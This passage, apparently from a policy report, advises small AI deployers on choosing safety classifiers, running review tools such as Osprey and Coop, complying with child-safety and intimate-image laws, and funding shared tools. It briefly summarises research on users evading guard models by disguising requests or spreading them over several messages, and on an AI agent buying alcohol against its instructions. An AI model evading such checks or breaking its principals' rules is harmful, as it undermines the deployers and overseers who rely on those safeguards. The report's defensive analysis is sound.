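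Better training data can narrow the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a model trained for English and ten Indian languages, whose F1 on prompts averaged only about 0.01 lower in the Indian languages than in English. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the model's developers, and the test didn't include the difficult look-alikes used in the other study. A long list of supported languages is much weaker evidence that a classifier works well in each of them. PolyGuard's 17 training languages, for example, include Arabic and Hindi.

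### Why a good benchmark score may not carry over

Benchmarks define harmful content differently. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which a user can treat as either safe or unsafe. Wang and Li report that the 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4 on the Aegis test when they counted controversial prompts as unsafe, and 76.0 when they counted them as safe. On a test from OpenAI, the stricter setting scored 68.8 and the looser one 81.3. A deployer whose rules resemble OpenAI's would want the looser setting.

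Researchers can also get very different scores for the same model on a benchmark with the same name. Wang and Li report an F1 of 64.2 for the guard model WildGuard on SafeRLHF, a collection of chatbot replies, and *RealGuard* (2026) reports 64.1, but *PGuard* reports 92.5. The researchers may have selected or labelled the examples differently. A founder should compare models within one table rather than pick the highest number from several papers.

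Test scores can also mislead when the test data resembles the training data. Li and colleagues trained their model on parts of four public collections and tested it on other parts of the same collections. They label these results separately from tests on unfamiliar data, which is good practice. Still, a model can learn one collection's style and definitions without learning to judge a tutoring site's messages. Wang and Li's model scored 95.4 on SafeRLHF, about 25 points above every competitor in their table, but was slightly behind the best competitor on BeaverTails, another collection of replies. Its advantage on SafeRLHF may therefore not appear on a deployer's service.

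Most benchmark items are also short. Na found that LeanGuard could match GuardReasoner-1B while reading at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words), because the important part usually comes early. The PolicyLM version that Baseten hosts checks single messages of up to 2,048 tokens. Both limits are poorly suited to catching a companion chatbot that comes to encourage self-harm over several weeks, because each reply may look kind by itself. A deployer can check several recent messages together, but this costs more and exposes more private conversation to the tool.

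Some users will try to get past the classifier by disguising a request or spreading it over several messages. *TRACE* found that guard models handled some kinds of disguise much worse than others, and *HE-Guardrail* notes that attacks spread over a conversation succeed even against tools that check the whole session. A benchmark score from ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will stop a determined attacker, who can also keep trying until something works.

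A model that detects dangerous content may also miss violations of a deployer's rules. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on records of AI agents using websites. In one example, an agent buys alcohol although its instructions forbid it. The Llama Guard models often labelled such rule-breaking as safe. A fixed list of harms doesn't cover this purchase, because buying alcohol isn't dangerous in the usual sense.

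### How a small team could choose

*Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) announces a guide by ROOST and Musubi that compares models on four points: accuracy on the deployer's own policy, cost at the deployer's scale, speed, and how easily the model adapts to policy changes. These points are sensible, but Musubi sells the kind of model the guide helps people choose.

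The tutoring site's founder can estimate accuracy without a research team by running each candidate model over 1,000 ordinary messages and reading everything it flags. If a model flags 40 and 38 are harmless, it would wrongly block nearly 4% of messages. The founder also needs a set of messages that break the rules, because a random sample may contain very few. Some can come from old complaints, and the founder can write others. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that testing about 200 examples per language would usually reveal if one language had an error rate of 20% and the others 10%. Finding a difference half that size would take about 800 per language.

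Deployers who run a classifier themselves are limited by their hardware. At the usual 16-bit precision, each billion parameters takes about 2 GB of memory. LeanGuard needs less than 1 GB for its parameters, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of PolicyLM about 3.4 GB, and Llama Guard 4 about 24 GB. FriendliAI, which hosts Shieldstral, lists it as a 3-billion-parameter model that runs on a single graphics processor. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 needs about 62 GB, more than an ordinary gaming computer has.

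A bigger safety model isn't always better. In the *RealGuard* tests of chatbot replies, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 64.4 and missed nearly half of the harmful replies. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, a twentieth the size, had an F1 of 79.2 in strict mode.

Delay matters most for replies, because a chatbot usually shows them word by word. If the classifier waits for the full reply, the user has already read it. PGuard avoids this wait by reading signals from inside the chatbot's model as it writes. In its developers' tests, PGuard needed no more than the first tenth of the text to flag 86% of the unsafe replies it caught, and it added at most 2.3% to a large model's running time. It could suit a deployer that runs an open-weight model, but it won't work with a hosted model, because the deployer can't access those signals.

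### What a cascade saves

In a cascade, a small model checks everything and sends only the doubtful cases to a larger one. Researchers have proposed several versions, including *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In the simplest version, the small model allows any message that scores below a low threshold and forwards the rest.

Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to have Gemini 3.5 check their 4,000 posts against written instructions, or $12.25 per thousand. The price rises with the length of the instructions sent with each post, and checking with the cheapest set cost $26, or $6.50 per thousand. The example below applies the $12.25 rate to an app that checks 10,000 messages a day, some with pictures. Text alone would probably cost less. The example also assumes that renting a machine costs $0.50 an hour for a small classifier and $3 an hour for Gemma 4.

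| Set-up | Cost per day | Cost per thousand messages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 checks everything | $122.50 | $12.25 |
| Gemma 4 checks everything on a rented machine | $72 | $7.20 |
| A small model checks everything and sends 5% to Gemini 3.5 | $18.13 | $1.81 |

The cascade costs about $540 a month, compared with about $3,700 for sending everything to Gemini. If the small model takes 0.2 seconds and the larger one takes 6, as Gemini 3 Flash did in the PolicyShiftBench test, the cascade also delays 95% of messages by 0.2 seconds instead of 6.

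Gemma 4 is cheaper than Gemini here, but the company pays for the machine even when nobody is using the app. The machine can also fall behind at busy times. In the Bluesky study, Gemma processed about 49 posts a minute. If all 10,000 messages arrived in the three hours after school, about 56 would come in each minute and a queue would build up.

The larger model can't catch violations that the small one doesn't forward. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 messages break the rules, and the small model forwards 45 of them. In the Bluesky study, Gemini caught 87% of the violations among posts that resembled known ones. At that rate it would catch about 39 of the 45, so the cascade would catch 78% of all 50. Lowering the small model's threshold would help, but would send more messages to Gemini and raise the bill.

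Language gaps can make this much worse. If the small model gives low scores to hateful messages in Arabic, those messages never reach the larger model. A deployer could send all Arabic messages straight to the larger model, after checking that it does better in Arabic.

A company that gets fewer than about 1,000 messages a day doesn't need a cascade, because at these prices renting a machine for the small model costs more than it saves. The company could avoid the rental by running a model like LeanGuard on a server it already has. Or it could use OpenAI's free moderation service for the first check, if its rules fit OpenAI's categories and its users accept that their messages go to OpenAI.

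Whichever setup the company chooses, it still needs someone to review flags before it punishes a user. Baseten advises sending PolicyLM's flags for review and keeping a person or a stronger model involved in decisions such as bans.

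## Can a small team review, act on and report what the tools flag?

Since early 2026, small companies have been able to use free software from ROOST for most of the clerical work that follows a flag. They still need people to make the decisions and an engineer to connect the software to their app.

ROOST launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, with money from Google, OpenAI, Discord and others. Discord, a chat service, wanted shared tools partly because of a bad experience with a vendor. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) recounts how Twitter bought Smyte, a startup that screened content for other companies, in 2018 and cut off its customers 30 minutes after announcing the deal. Discord was one of those customers and had to build a replacement. A company that runs free software on its own servers can't be cut off this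 way, but it has to keep the software working.

### What Osprey and Coop do

Osprey, which Discord built and donated, processes events as they happen. An event is a small record of something a user did, such as signing up or uploading a picture. Miller and Ayu explain in *Osprey* that the program checks each event against the company's rules. It can then return a verdict such as "reject", or give an account or email address a label that later rules can use.

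A photo-editing app might have a rule that when an account less than a day old uploads a picture from an internet address labelled "used by a banned account", the app rejects the upload and labels the account for checking.

Bluesky uses a rule of this kind against T-shirt spam. It labels a new account as a spammer if the account comes from a high-risk country and links to a known spam site. The rule takes about 20 lines of code, according to ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* (2026). Bluesky's rules trigger more than 100,000 enforcement actions a day, far more than its staff could review one by one. A badly written rule could therefore affect many users before anyone noticed. In May, ROOST (2026) was still planning a way to test rules without applying them.

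Rules can also fail silently. ROOST's *Osprey Rules* warns that Osprey generally skips a rule if a piece of data is missing. If the photo app forgot to send the account's age, the example rule would never fire, and the founder might think there was nothing to flag. Discord also kept most of its rules private, along with the service it uses to count events, so a small company gets the engine but has to write rules for its own app.

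Reviewers use Coop, which sorts flagged items into queues, shows their context, records decisions and files reports with NCMEC. ROOST says most companies start with Coop and add Osprey later. A three-person app could reasonably do without Osprey until banned users start coming back.

### One image through both programs

Suppose the photo app uses both programs, and a user uploads the picture from the earlier example, which scored 0.91 for possible CSAM. The steps below draw on ROOST's *Meet Coop V.0* and the *Child Safety (NCMEC)* part of its Coop user guide.

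1. The app sends Osprey a record of the upload. The account is two hours old and shares an address with a banned user, so the rule matches. The app refuses to edit the picture but keeps it for review.
2. The app's own code sends the picture to Coop, because the two programs still run independently.
3. Coop finds no match on the hash lists. The classifier's score is above the company's threshold, so Coop puts the picture in a restricted queue for suspected child abuse.
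4. Coop gathers all the pictures the app holds from that user into one case. If the user already has an open case, it adds the new picture there.
5. A reviewer opens the case, with the pictures blurred or in greyscale. The reviewer decides that they show abuse, selects the type of offence, and grades each picture by the child's stage of development and what is happening. One optional label marks a file as AI-generated.
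6. The reviewer submits the report, and Coop sends it to NCMEC with the files and available details about the user.
7. The reviewer also chooses to ban the user. Coop notifies the app, whose own code deletes the picture and closes the account.

Gathering a user's pictures into one case should produce better reports than Invoke's practice of sending a report for every flagged prompt. But this works only if the app keeps the pictures. If the app deletes uploads after editing them, the reviewer may have only one picture to examine.

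The company must register with NCMEC before it can send anything. It also has to write the code for steps 1, 2 and 7. In Off Protocol's June 2026 interview *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*, ROOST's head of product, Juliet Shen, agreed that Coop lacked a ready-made example of how to feed content into it. An experienced engineer could probably write one fairly quickly, but a founder who built an app without much programming knowledge might get stuck.

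### Turning a startup's product into free software

Coop began as Cove, a startup's moderation product used by Notion and other companies. ROOST acquired the technology in July 2025. ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) describes getting the code as the easy part, because the startup had run the software for its customers and nobody else could host it.

The original depended on Amazon's cloud services and Snowflake, a commercial data warehouse. ROOST replaced the Amazon services with packages that run on other servers, and added support for free databases. It also redesigned the software for a single organisation instead of many customers, and wrote instructions for people who had never seen the code. The first public version came out in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June.

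Early versions needed about 20 GB of memory, which was a lot for a company just starting to moderate. Version 1.0 needs about 8 GB. Alex Garnett of Bluesky, who hosted the interview with Shen, said a suitable server costs about $10 a month. But ROOST (2026) still lists memory leaks to fix and a database setup to simplify. As of May, ROOST hadn't hired any full-time engineers for its development team, so early adopters probably had to solve some problems themselves.

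### What Kyodo's figures show

ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) gives the most detailed example of a small team using Coop. Cybersoup's Kyodo is a messaging app for people who share interests such as games or anime, and some of its users are children. Its old review system had no queues, the backlog kept growing, and staff filed every NCMEC report by hand.

Kyodo now pays $260 a month to run Coop for six reviewers. In one week they reviewed about 5,600 cases, or about 930 each, which is nearly 190 a day in a five-day week. Kyodo also sent NCMEC 19 reports in under two weeks.

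The $260 covers servers and databases, not wages. The table shows what the reviewing might cost at an illustrative wage of $20 an hour.

| Average time per case | Team's hours per week | Hours per reviewer | Wages per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 47 | 8 | about $4,000 |
| 1 minute | 93 | 16 | about $8,100 |
| 3 minutes | 280 | 47 | about $24,300 |

Even at 30 seconds a case, paid reviewers would cost about 15 times as much as the software. If cases took more than about two and a half minutes on average, six full-time reviewers would fall behind.

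Most of Kyodo's cases must have been fairly simple. In one week, only 24 went through its child-safety process, about 0.4% of 5,600. A photo app whose flags are nearly all suspected child abuse shouldn't expect one person to get through 930 a week.

ROOST wrote this account of its own product, and there was no comparison group. ROOST says the 19 threats to children would otherwise have gone undetected, but this is hard to establish because Kyodo was already reporting some cases by hand and ROOST gives no earlier count to compare with the 19. The claim that Coop saved time is more convincing, because its connection to NCMEC replaces work that staff used to do for every report.

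Unlike small deployers, Kyodo also started with reviewers and with engineers who had built its previous system. Even those engineers had trouble installing Coop, partly because the instructions were incomplete, and ROOST's contributors helped them fix errors. ROOST also arranged a working session with NCMEC to improve Kyodo's reports. It probably couldn't give this much help to thousands of companies.

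ROOST's other main cost figure has the same limitation. In November it said an unnamed organisation with tens of millions of users had cut its safety team's costs by about 95%. But ROOST's June announcement, *Coop 1.0*, gives 95% as the reduction in the cost of *tools*. A company that pays reviewers would save a much smaller share of its total costs.

### Do generative AI companies use the software?

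The known users are mostly social and chat services. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* describes Osprey as built for "social and gaming platforms" and names Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users. ROOST says Coop's users include newsrooms, fan communities, chat apps and nonprofits. None of the users it names mainly offers an image generator or a companion chatbot.

Notion comes closest, because its workspace software lets people build AI agents. But it isn't a small deployer, and the safety work it has described mostly concerns spam, phishing and other suspicious activity. Other AI companies may run Coop without telling ROOST, since anyone can download it.

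Evidence from social apps may not apply to an image generator. On a messaging app, people who receive abuse can report it, and reviewers can start from those reports. An image generator would probably get few such reports, so its reviewers would depend almost entirely on automatic detection.

Coop lets a company define its own types of content, so one that runs an image generator could put a prompt and the resulting picture into one item. Coop can also attach conversation files to an NCMEC report. If the company attached the prompts, NCMEC could tell whether the user had generated a new image or uploaded an old one, which the "Generative AI" box alone doesn't show.

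### What the company still has to provide

Coop records reviewers' decisions, but the company using it has to train the reviewers. ROOST plans to add second reviews and test cases with agreed answers, which would help a company find its reviewers' mistakes. A company with one reviewer would have nobody to do the second review.

Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 full-time jobs before holidays and sickness. Kyodo's six reviewers could just about manage this if they all worked full time, but a three-person company can't. A photo-editing app can use automatic rules to hold suspicious pictures until morning. Waiting until morning wouldn't help a chatbot user who mentions suicide at 3 a.m., so a small company needs an automatic reply that directs the user to a crisis service.

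Reviewers also need protection from what they see. Coop can blur pictures, show them in greyscale and mute videos. Shen wants to add a short game like Tetris, which she says can reduce the mental-health effects of the work. These features may well help, but a reviewer still has to look closely enough to grade the abuse. The company also has to arrange counselling, breaks and someone to take over when the reviewer needs to stop.

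Illegal images need secure handling too. By default, Coop restricts suspected child abuse cases to administrators, moderation managers and child-safety moderators, but in a three-person company the administrator may be whoever set up the server. Coop also runs on the company's own systems, which ROOST presents as an advantage because the company controls its data. But the company may then have abuse images on its servers, and someone has to keep them out of ordinary backups and away from other staff.

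Coop has a separate process for appeals, but ROOST has decided not to build tools for end users. A company using Coop therefore has to build its own appeal form and "report" button, and find someone other than the original reviewer to decide appeals.

### Ways to manage without a review team

A company could hire outside reviewers. Coop has an "external moderator" role that lets them handle ordinary cases but, by default, not suspected child abuse. Contractors could resolve scam and harassment cases overnight, but the founder would still have to handle the most distressing ones. The company could give a contractor wider access, but it would have to be very confident in that contractor's training and security.

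Small deployers might do better to share a review team. *T&S Across the Fediverse* (Blaede, 2026) suggests that independent social media servers with no safety staff could opt into shared trust-and-safety providers. A similar provider could cover nights and child-safety reviews for small AI apps. But developers are still working out the specifications for the fediverse version, and ROOST doesn't run a review service.

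Volunteers are a weaker substitute. The fediverse traditionally moderates by hand, and Evan Prodromou, who helped write its main protocol, told a conference that this came from vulnerable communities that distrust automated systems. Volunteers may understand such a community better than any contractor. But customers of an image app have little reason to work for it unpaid, and they would have to read other customers' private prompts. Nobody should ask them to look at suspected child abuse without training and support. They could more reasonably help moderate a public gallery or forum.

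AI reviewers could reduce the workload much more. In *How to Deploy AI Agents for Safety*, Shen, Raghunandan and colleagues propose three limited roles for them. An investigation agent gathers evidence and opens a case, an assistant agent summarises the case for a human reviewer, and a production agent takes one narrow type of action when its confidence is high. Notion uses all three and says investigations that took an hour now take a few minutes. The payment company Block uses agents to prepare summaries, but not to enforce its rules.

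If agents cut the average case from three minutes to one, a workload like Kyodo's would fall from 280 hours a week to 93. However, Shen and colleagues work for ROOST and companies that use its tools, and they report time saved without giving error rates. A small company would also have to write the agents' instructions and keep checking a sample of their decisions. Notion lets its agents act against spam and phishing, where a mistake is usually easy to reverse. A mistaken report of child abuse is much harder to undo, so a person should still decide whether to report it.

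Removing the risky feature may be the cheapest option. A tutoring site that lets students upload homework photos could ask them to type the question instead, and a companion app could remove pictures. Some users would leave, but the company would no longer need anyone to review images. A photo editor can't do this because it needs uploads to work.

Garnett said in the interview that two-person teams attend to other work before moderation. If such a team can do without uploads, it would probably be better off leaving them out until it has a reviewer than installing Coop and never checking the review queue.

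## Do laws help small deployers or burden them?

By December 2026, a small company with users in the United States, Britain and the European Union may have to follow six or more laws on abusive content, few of which exempt small companies. These laws give a founder a reason to act and sometimes a list of what to do. But some set deadlines that are hard to meet without staff, and criminal law can prevent a company from testing whether its image model will produce CSAM.

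### United States

*STOP CSAM Only Harms Americans' Privacy*, from the digital-rights group EFF, explains that a platform that knows about CSAM on its service must report it to NCMEC or face criminal and civil penalties. The law doesn't impose a general duty to search, so a founder who installs a classifier and looks at what it flags can acquire a duty to report that a less careful competitor avoids.

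The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking, and raised the maximum fines for knowingly failing to report. Enticement often happens in text, so the duty now matters to services that handle no pictures. According to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), companies must also keep reported material for a year.

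Companies seem to respond to such duties. Trafficking reports rose from 5,976 in the first half of 2024 to 62,891 in the first half of 2025, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025), which attributes the jump to the Act. The figures don't show how many of the extra reports were useful.

The Take It Down Act covers intimate images, real or AI-generated, published without the subject's consent. It applies to websites and apps that provide a forum for user-generated content, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). Since 19 May 2026, these platforms have had to remove an image, and any known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, enforces this rule, and each violation can cost $53,088.

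A small company can't count on escaping notice. *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down*, by the law firm Reed Smith, points out that the agency can check a site for the required notice just by visiting it. One complaint about an image that stayed up after a valid request is also enough to show a violation.

State laws on AI-generated CSAM mostly target the people who make or share it, according to Stanford CIS (2025), although some states have begun to target nudify apps.

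### United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. In *The Online Safety Act*, written for Parliament, Woodhouse (2026) explains that since March 2025 the first two kinds of service have had to reduce the risk of illegal use and have a system for removing illegal content.

According to *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), from the regulator Ofcom, a chatbot is outside the Act if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. A tutoring bot that answers each student privately from its own model would be outside the Act. If the site added a page where students could post their chats, the Act would cover that part of the service.

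The government plans to close this gap. In *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), DCMS, the department responsible for online safety, announced a consultation on 8 December that also covers image, video and audio generators. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government intends to put regulations before Parliament later that year.

Ofcom's codes of practice list measures that companies can take to meet their duties. The online safety minister put stricter versions before Parliament on 16 November (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). The stricter codes recommend that relevant services match uploads against hashes of known CSAM, use technology to detect new CSAM, and ban users who generate or share it. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the measures take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them. These recommendations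 could help a founder who doesn't know where to start, especially as free tools exist for detecting both known and new CSAM.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 adds a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images after a report. It also creates offences of making or supplying tools that generate CSAM or fake intimate images. Companies as well as individuals can commit these offences, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026). The government says the CSAM offence targets people who adapt models for abuse and won't criminalise ordinary AI developers. The Act is coming into force in stages, and only some provisions took effect on 29 June, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

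Fines under the Online Safety Act can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a company with £1 million in revenue could be fined up to 18 times that amount. Ofcom would presumably fine such a company far less, but the maximum could easily frighten a founder who can't afford a lawyer.

### European Union

The Digital Services Act exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and turnover below €10 million from some duties. These include duties on transparency, user appeals and trusted flaggers (organisations whose reports get priority), according to *Addressing Illegal Harms on Small and Emerging Platforms* (Bradley, 2025), a brief for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism. Small companies still have to remove illegal content once someone reports it.

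The terrorist-content regulation has applied to hosting services of every size since June 2022. A company has one hour to remove terrorist content after a national authority orders it to. If a company receives two orders in 12 months, an authority may require it to take preventive measures, which the authority may adjust to the company's size.

The AI Act is the most relevant of the three to image generators. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it to ban AI systems that produce CSAM or nonconsensual intimate images of identifiable people, and the ban took effect on 2 December. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the ban applies to systems sold for that purpose and to those put on the market "without reasonable safety measures" against it. An image app with no filters could therefore break the law even if its founder never intended it for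 abuse.

It isn't yet clear what counts as reasonable. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices date from February 2025 and don't cover the new ban.

The Act also requires generated images, video, audio and text to carry a machine-readable mark. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), this has applied since 2 August to systems launched on or after that date, and since 2 December to older ones. These duties fall on the "provider", the Act's word for a company that puts an AI system on the market, so they can apply to the maker of a small app even if another company trained the model. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company outside the EU isn't exempt if people use its output there.

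### What a five-person company would have to build

Suppose five people in the United States run an image generator with users in all three places. Users can upload photos, generate pictures and post them in a public gallery. The company forbids pornography and has a turnover of €1 million.

| What it has to build | Law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A way to report child exploitation it knows about to NCMEC, and secure storage for a year | US reporting law, including the REPORT Act | In force |
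| A clear notice and request form for intimate images, with removal of the image and known copies in 48 hours | Take It Down Act | In force |
| A written risk assessment, measures to reduce illegal use, and a removal system | UK Online Safety Act | In force |
| 48-hour removal of reported intimate images | UK Crime and Policing Act | Passed; starting in stages |
| Hash matching, detection of new CSAM and user bans, where Ofcom's codes recommend them | Amended UK codes | Before Parliament |
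| A way to report illegal content, and removal | EU Digital Services Act | In force |
| A contact who can act on a removal order within an hour | EU terrorist-content regulation | In force |
| Reasonable safeguards against generating CSAM or non-consensual intimate images | EU AI Act | In force |
| A machine-readable mark on generated images | EU AI Act | In force |

The company can combine some of this work. One form can take reports from all three places, and the company can use a hash of each removed image to find copies in the gallery. Free review software can send the reports to NCMEC. The company could mark images with C2PA, an open standard for recording where a file came from.

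Shared tools help less with deadlines. If a request to remove a fake nude arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday, the company has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to decide whether the request is valid and, if it is, remove the picture. Five people can take turns covering weekends, but a founder working alone can't easily go on holiday.

A five-person company may never receive a removal order, though the one-hour rule looks impossible to meet when everyone sleeps at the same time. Bradley cites 239 removal orders sent through Europol's system in 2023, most of them apparently from Germany. A phone number that wakes somebody up is probably more sensible than a night shift.

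Removing the gallery would reduce the legal burden considerably. If users could see only their own pictures, the Take It Down Act's removal rule would probably no longer cover the company. The company would also fall outside the Online Safety Act for now, provided its model couldn't generate pornography. But the model would be just as able to produce abusive pictures, and victims would have no public gallery where they might find them. The AI Act's safeguards and the US reporting duty would still apply.

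### Should small services be exempt?

Ofcom estimated in January 2025 that more than 100,000 services fall under the Online Safety Act. If its staff spent one hour on each, the work would take about 55 people a full year. Regulators therefore have to set priorities, and lawmakers have often based these on the number of users.

Under the Digital Services Act, only services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce systemic risks. Bradley argues that this misses much of the danger. Terrorists often choose small services because those services lack the capacity or the will to remove their material. A small service can also reach a huge audience in a few hours if larger ones send it traffic. After Twitch stopped the livestream of the Buffalo attack in 2022, a copy on Streamable, a smaller video site, received more than 3 million views, and people shared the link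 more than 47,000 times on Facebook.

Streamable later joined GIFCT, but some services are unlikely to cooperate. ISD ranked the 20 services that core Islamic State and al-Qaeda channels linked to most often between April 2024 and April 2025. Terrorists or their supporters probably ran five of them. The top one, a chat server linked to Islamic State, received 15,209 links, compared with 5,807 for Telegram. Reporting forms and risk assessments won't change how such a server operates, so regulators would have to act through the companies that provide its domain name or hosting.

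The opposite concern is that uniform duties favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and moderators over millions of users. Bradley acknowledges that smaller companies may respond by removing too much content or leaving a country, and some have left Britain. The video site Bitchute tripled its moderation team after Ofcom intervened, but withdrew from the UK in April 2025 and blamed the Online Safety Act. Gab and Kiwi Farms also blocked British users. All three sites had documented problems with harmful content, and people in Britain can still reach them through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

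Several small forums and Mastodon communities with no such record also shut down or blocked British users, citing the Act. The law can therefore drive away harmless services, but there is no count of how many. Some operators may have overestimated what the law required, which clearer guidance could have prevented.

Both sides have good reason to object to user numbers as the main test. Wikipedia has a vast audience and few staff for its size, and its owner challenged the Act's categories in court because it feared Wikipedia would fall into the strictest one. The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025 but left room for another if Ofcom puts Wikipedia in that category. Australia generally applies the same basic duties to services of all sizes, with some allowance for the type of service. Ofcom has set up a taskforce for "small but risky" services, which is a better approach than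 exempting all small services.

It makes sense to exempt small AI deployers from transparency reports but not from removing abuse, which is roughly what the Digital Services Act does. But a duty to remove abuse once someone reports it does little about abuse on a private image generator, because users seldom report images they asked for. The AI Act's requirement for safeguards is more useful for these generators, and a company can meet part of it with a free classifier.

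Regulators have started to investigate AI services of different sizes. In 2026 Ofcom opened investigations into X, over its Grok chatbot, and Novi Ltd, which runs the much less well-known Joi.com, according to Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms*. Ofcom couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way because of the gap in the Act. EU enforcement had barely begun by May 2025, when Bradley found that only three of 28 authorities had opened investigations under the Digital Services Act.

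### Why a company can't simply test its own model

Before launch, the five-person company would want to know whether its filters stop people from generating CSAM. The obvious test is to type what an offender would type, but if the filters failed, the tester would have created an illegal image.

Even directly prompting a model for CSAM is illegal in the United States, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn. Hotlines such as NCMEC are allowed to hold CSAM and train classifiers on it, but they can't generate it to test a model. Only law enforcement can do that, and it may lack the money or expertise.

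Developers therefore either avoid such tests or use harmless substitutes. Thorn suggests assuming that a model that can draw both children and naked adults can combine the two. Kale and colleagues tested this kind of combination by training image models on pictures of blonde people and separate pictures of people in glasses. The models could then generate blonde people in glasses, although the training pictures included none. In a related study, a model could still generate pictures of children wearing glasses after researchers had removed about 94% of the pictures of children from its training data.

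These experiments give a small deployer good reason not to trust an open-weight model merely because its maker says the training data was filtered. They can't show whether the deployer's own filters would recognise a real attempt at abuse. The deployer could test its prompt filter with the image model disconnected, so that no images are generated, but it should ask a lawyer first. It would still know little about how its output filter handles actual abuse images.

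The AI Act now makes this problem more serious because it requires a company to have reasonable safeguards that the company may have no lawful way to test fully.

### Protection for people who test

Britain has gone furthest. In November 2025 the government proposed letting "authorised testers" check AI systems for this risk (CARE, *Government to allow testing of AI systems*, 2025). The Crime and Policing Act now includes a testing defence, which lets a minister permit relevant organisations to possess CSAM image generators for purposes such as testing what the generators can do (UK government, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, 2026). A founder can't rely on the defence without permission, so a small company would more likely benefit if a permitted charity or testing firm checked the model it uses.

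The United States had no equivalent federal protection when Mithani examined the question in September 2025. Arkansas had exempted adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a tester there could still face federal charges. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes that states protect good-faith efforts to prevent CSAM, but state protections alone would not rule out federal charges.

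Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher, told Mithani that a narrow federal law would help most. The Department of Justice could also promise not to prosecute good-faith testers, as it did for security researchers in 2022, but a later administration could withdraw the promise. Private agreements between the department and individual companies wouldn't work for thousands of small deployers.

The proposed federal PROACTIV AI Data Act would protect companies from civil liability if they follow a government framework for finding CSAM in training data, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. This could help a developer that collects millions of pictures, but it would not help a company that downloads a finished model and wants to test what it can produce.

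The main risk of protecting testers is that offenders could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would work reasonably well for Google, which vets its hires, but anyone can set up a one-person company and call themselves its safety tester. Lawmakers would probably have to exclude the smallest deployers from immunity or make them apply for approval.

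Kale and colleagues instead want governments to let vetted institutions test models securely. If one institution tested a popular open-weight model and published the result, every small deployer using that model could learn from it without breaking the law. A deployer that had trained the model further could not rely on the result, and each company's filters would still need a separate test.

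## Who pays for shared tools, and what if everyone depends on the same ones?

Free tools still need engineers, servers and sometimes reviewers. Small deployers have good reason to pay for these tools as a group, but not individually. Much of the money therefore comes from large companies and charities, which can withdraw it.

### Why each company waits for the others

In a hypothetical example, a review tool costs $600,000 a year to build and maintain. Each of 1,000 small deployers would gain $2,000 a year from it, mostly in saved time. Together they would gain $2 million, more than three times the cost, but no single deployer would spend $600,000 to gain $2,000.

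If the 1,000 founders each paid $600, they would each be $1,400 better off. But once the tool exists, it is free to everyone, so a founder who expects the other 999 to pay can keep the $600 and still use it. A founder who expects the others not to pay would waste the $600 by paying. Not paying looks better in both cases, so the tool may never get built even though all the founders want it. Economists call such a tool a public good because its maker doesn't keep anyone from using it and one more user leaves no less for the others.

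A vendor can avoid this problem by charging for access, but then the companies with the least money won't have the tool. The $2 million also leaves out people who aren't customers. A teenager whose photo somebody wants to turn into a nude would benefit from a better filter, but has no account with the app.

A large company might pay for the whole tool itself. If it would gain $800,000 a year, spending $600,000 makes sense even if 1,000 others use the tool for free. Discord was in roughly this position when it lost its vendor, Smyte, and had to build its own tools. Its chief legal officer, Clint Smith, told Platformer that those tools already existed inside Snap, Reddit and other companies. Donating finished code, as Discord did with Osprey, costs even less, and outsiders may improve it. Large companies may also hope for goodwill from lawmakers, or for less abuse from smaller services.

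### What happened to IFTAS

Independent Federated Trust and Safety (IFTAS) is a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators on the fediverse's independent social media sites. It ran a scanning service that handled most of the tasks a server owner can't do without staff. The service compared pictures and videos with lists of known CSAM, and IFTAS reviewed the matches, reported them to NCMEC and stored the evidence.

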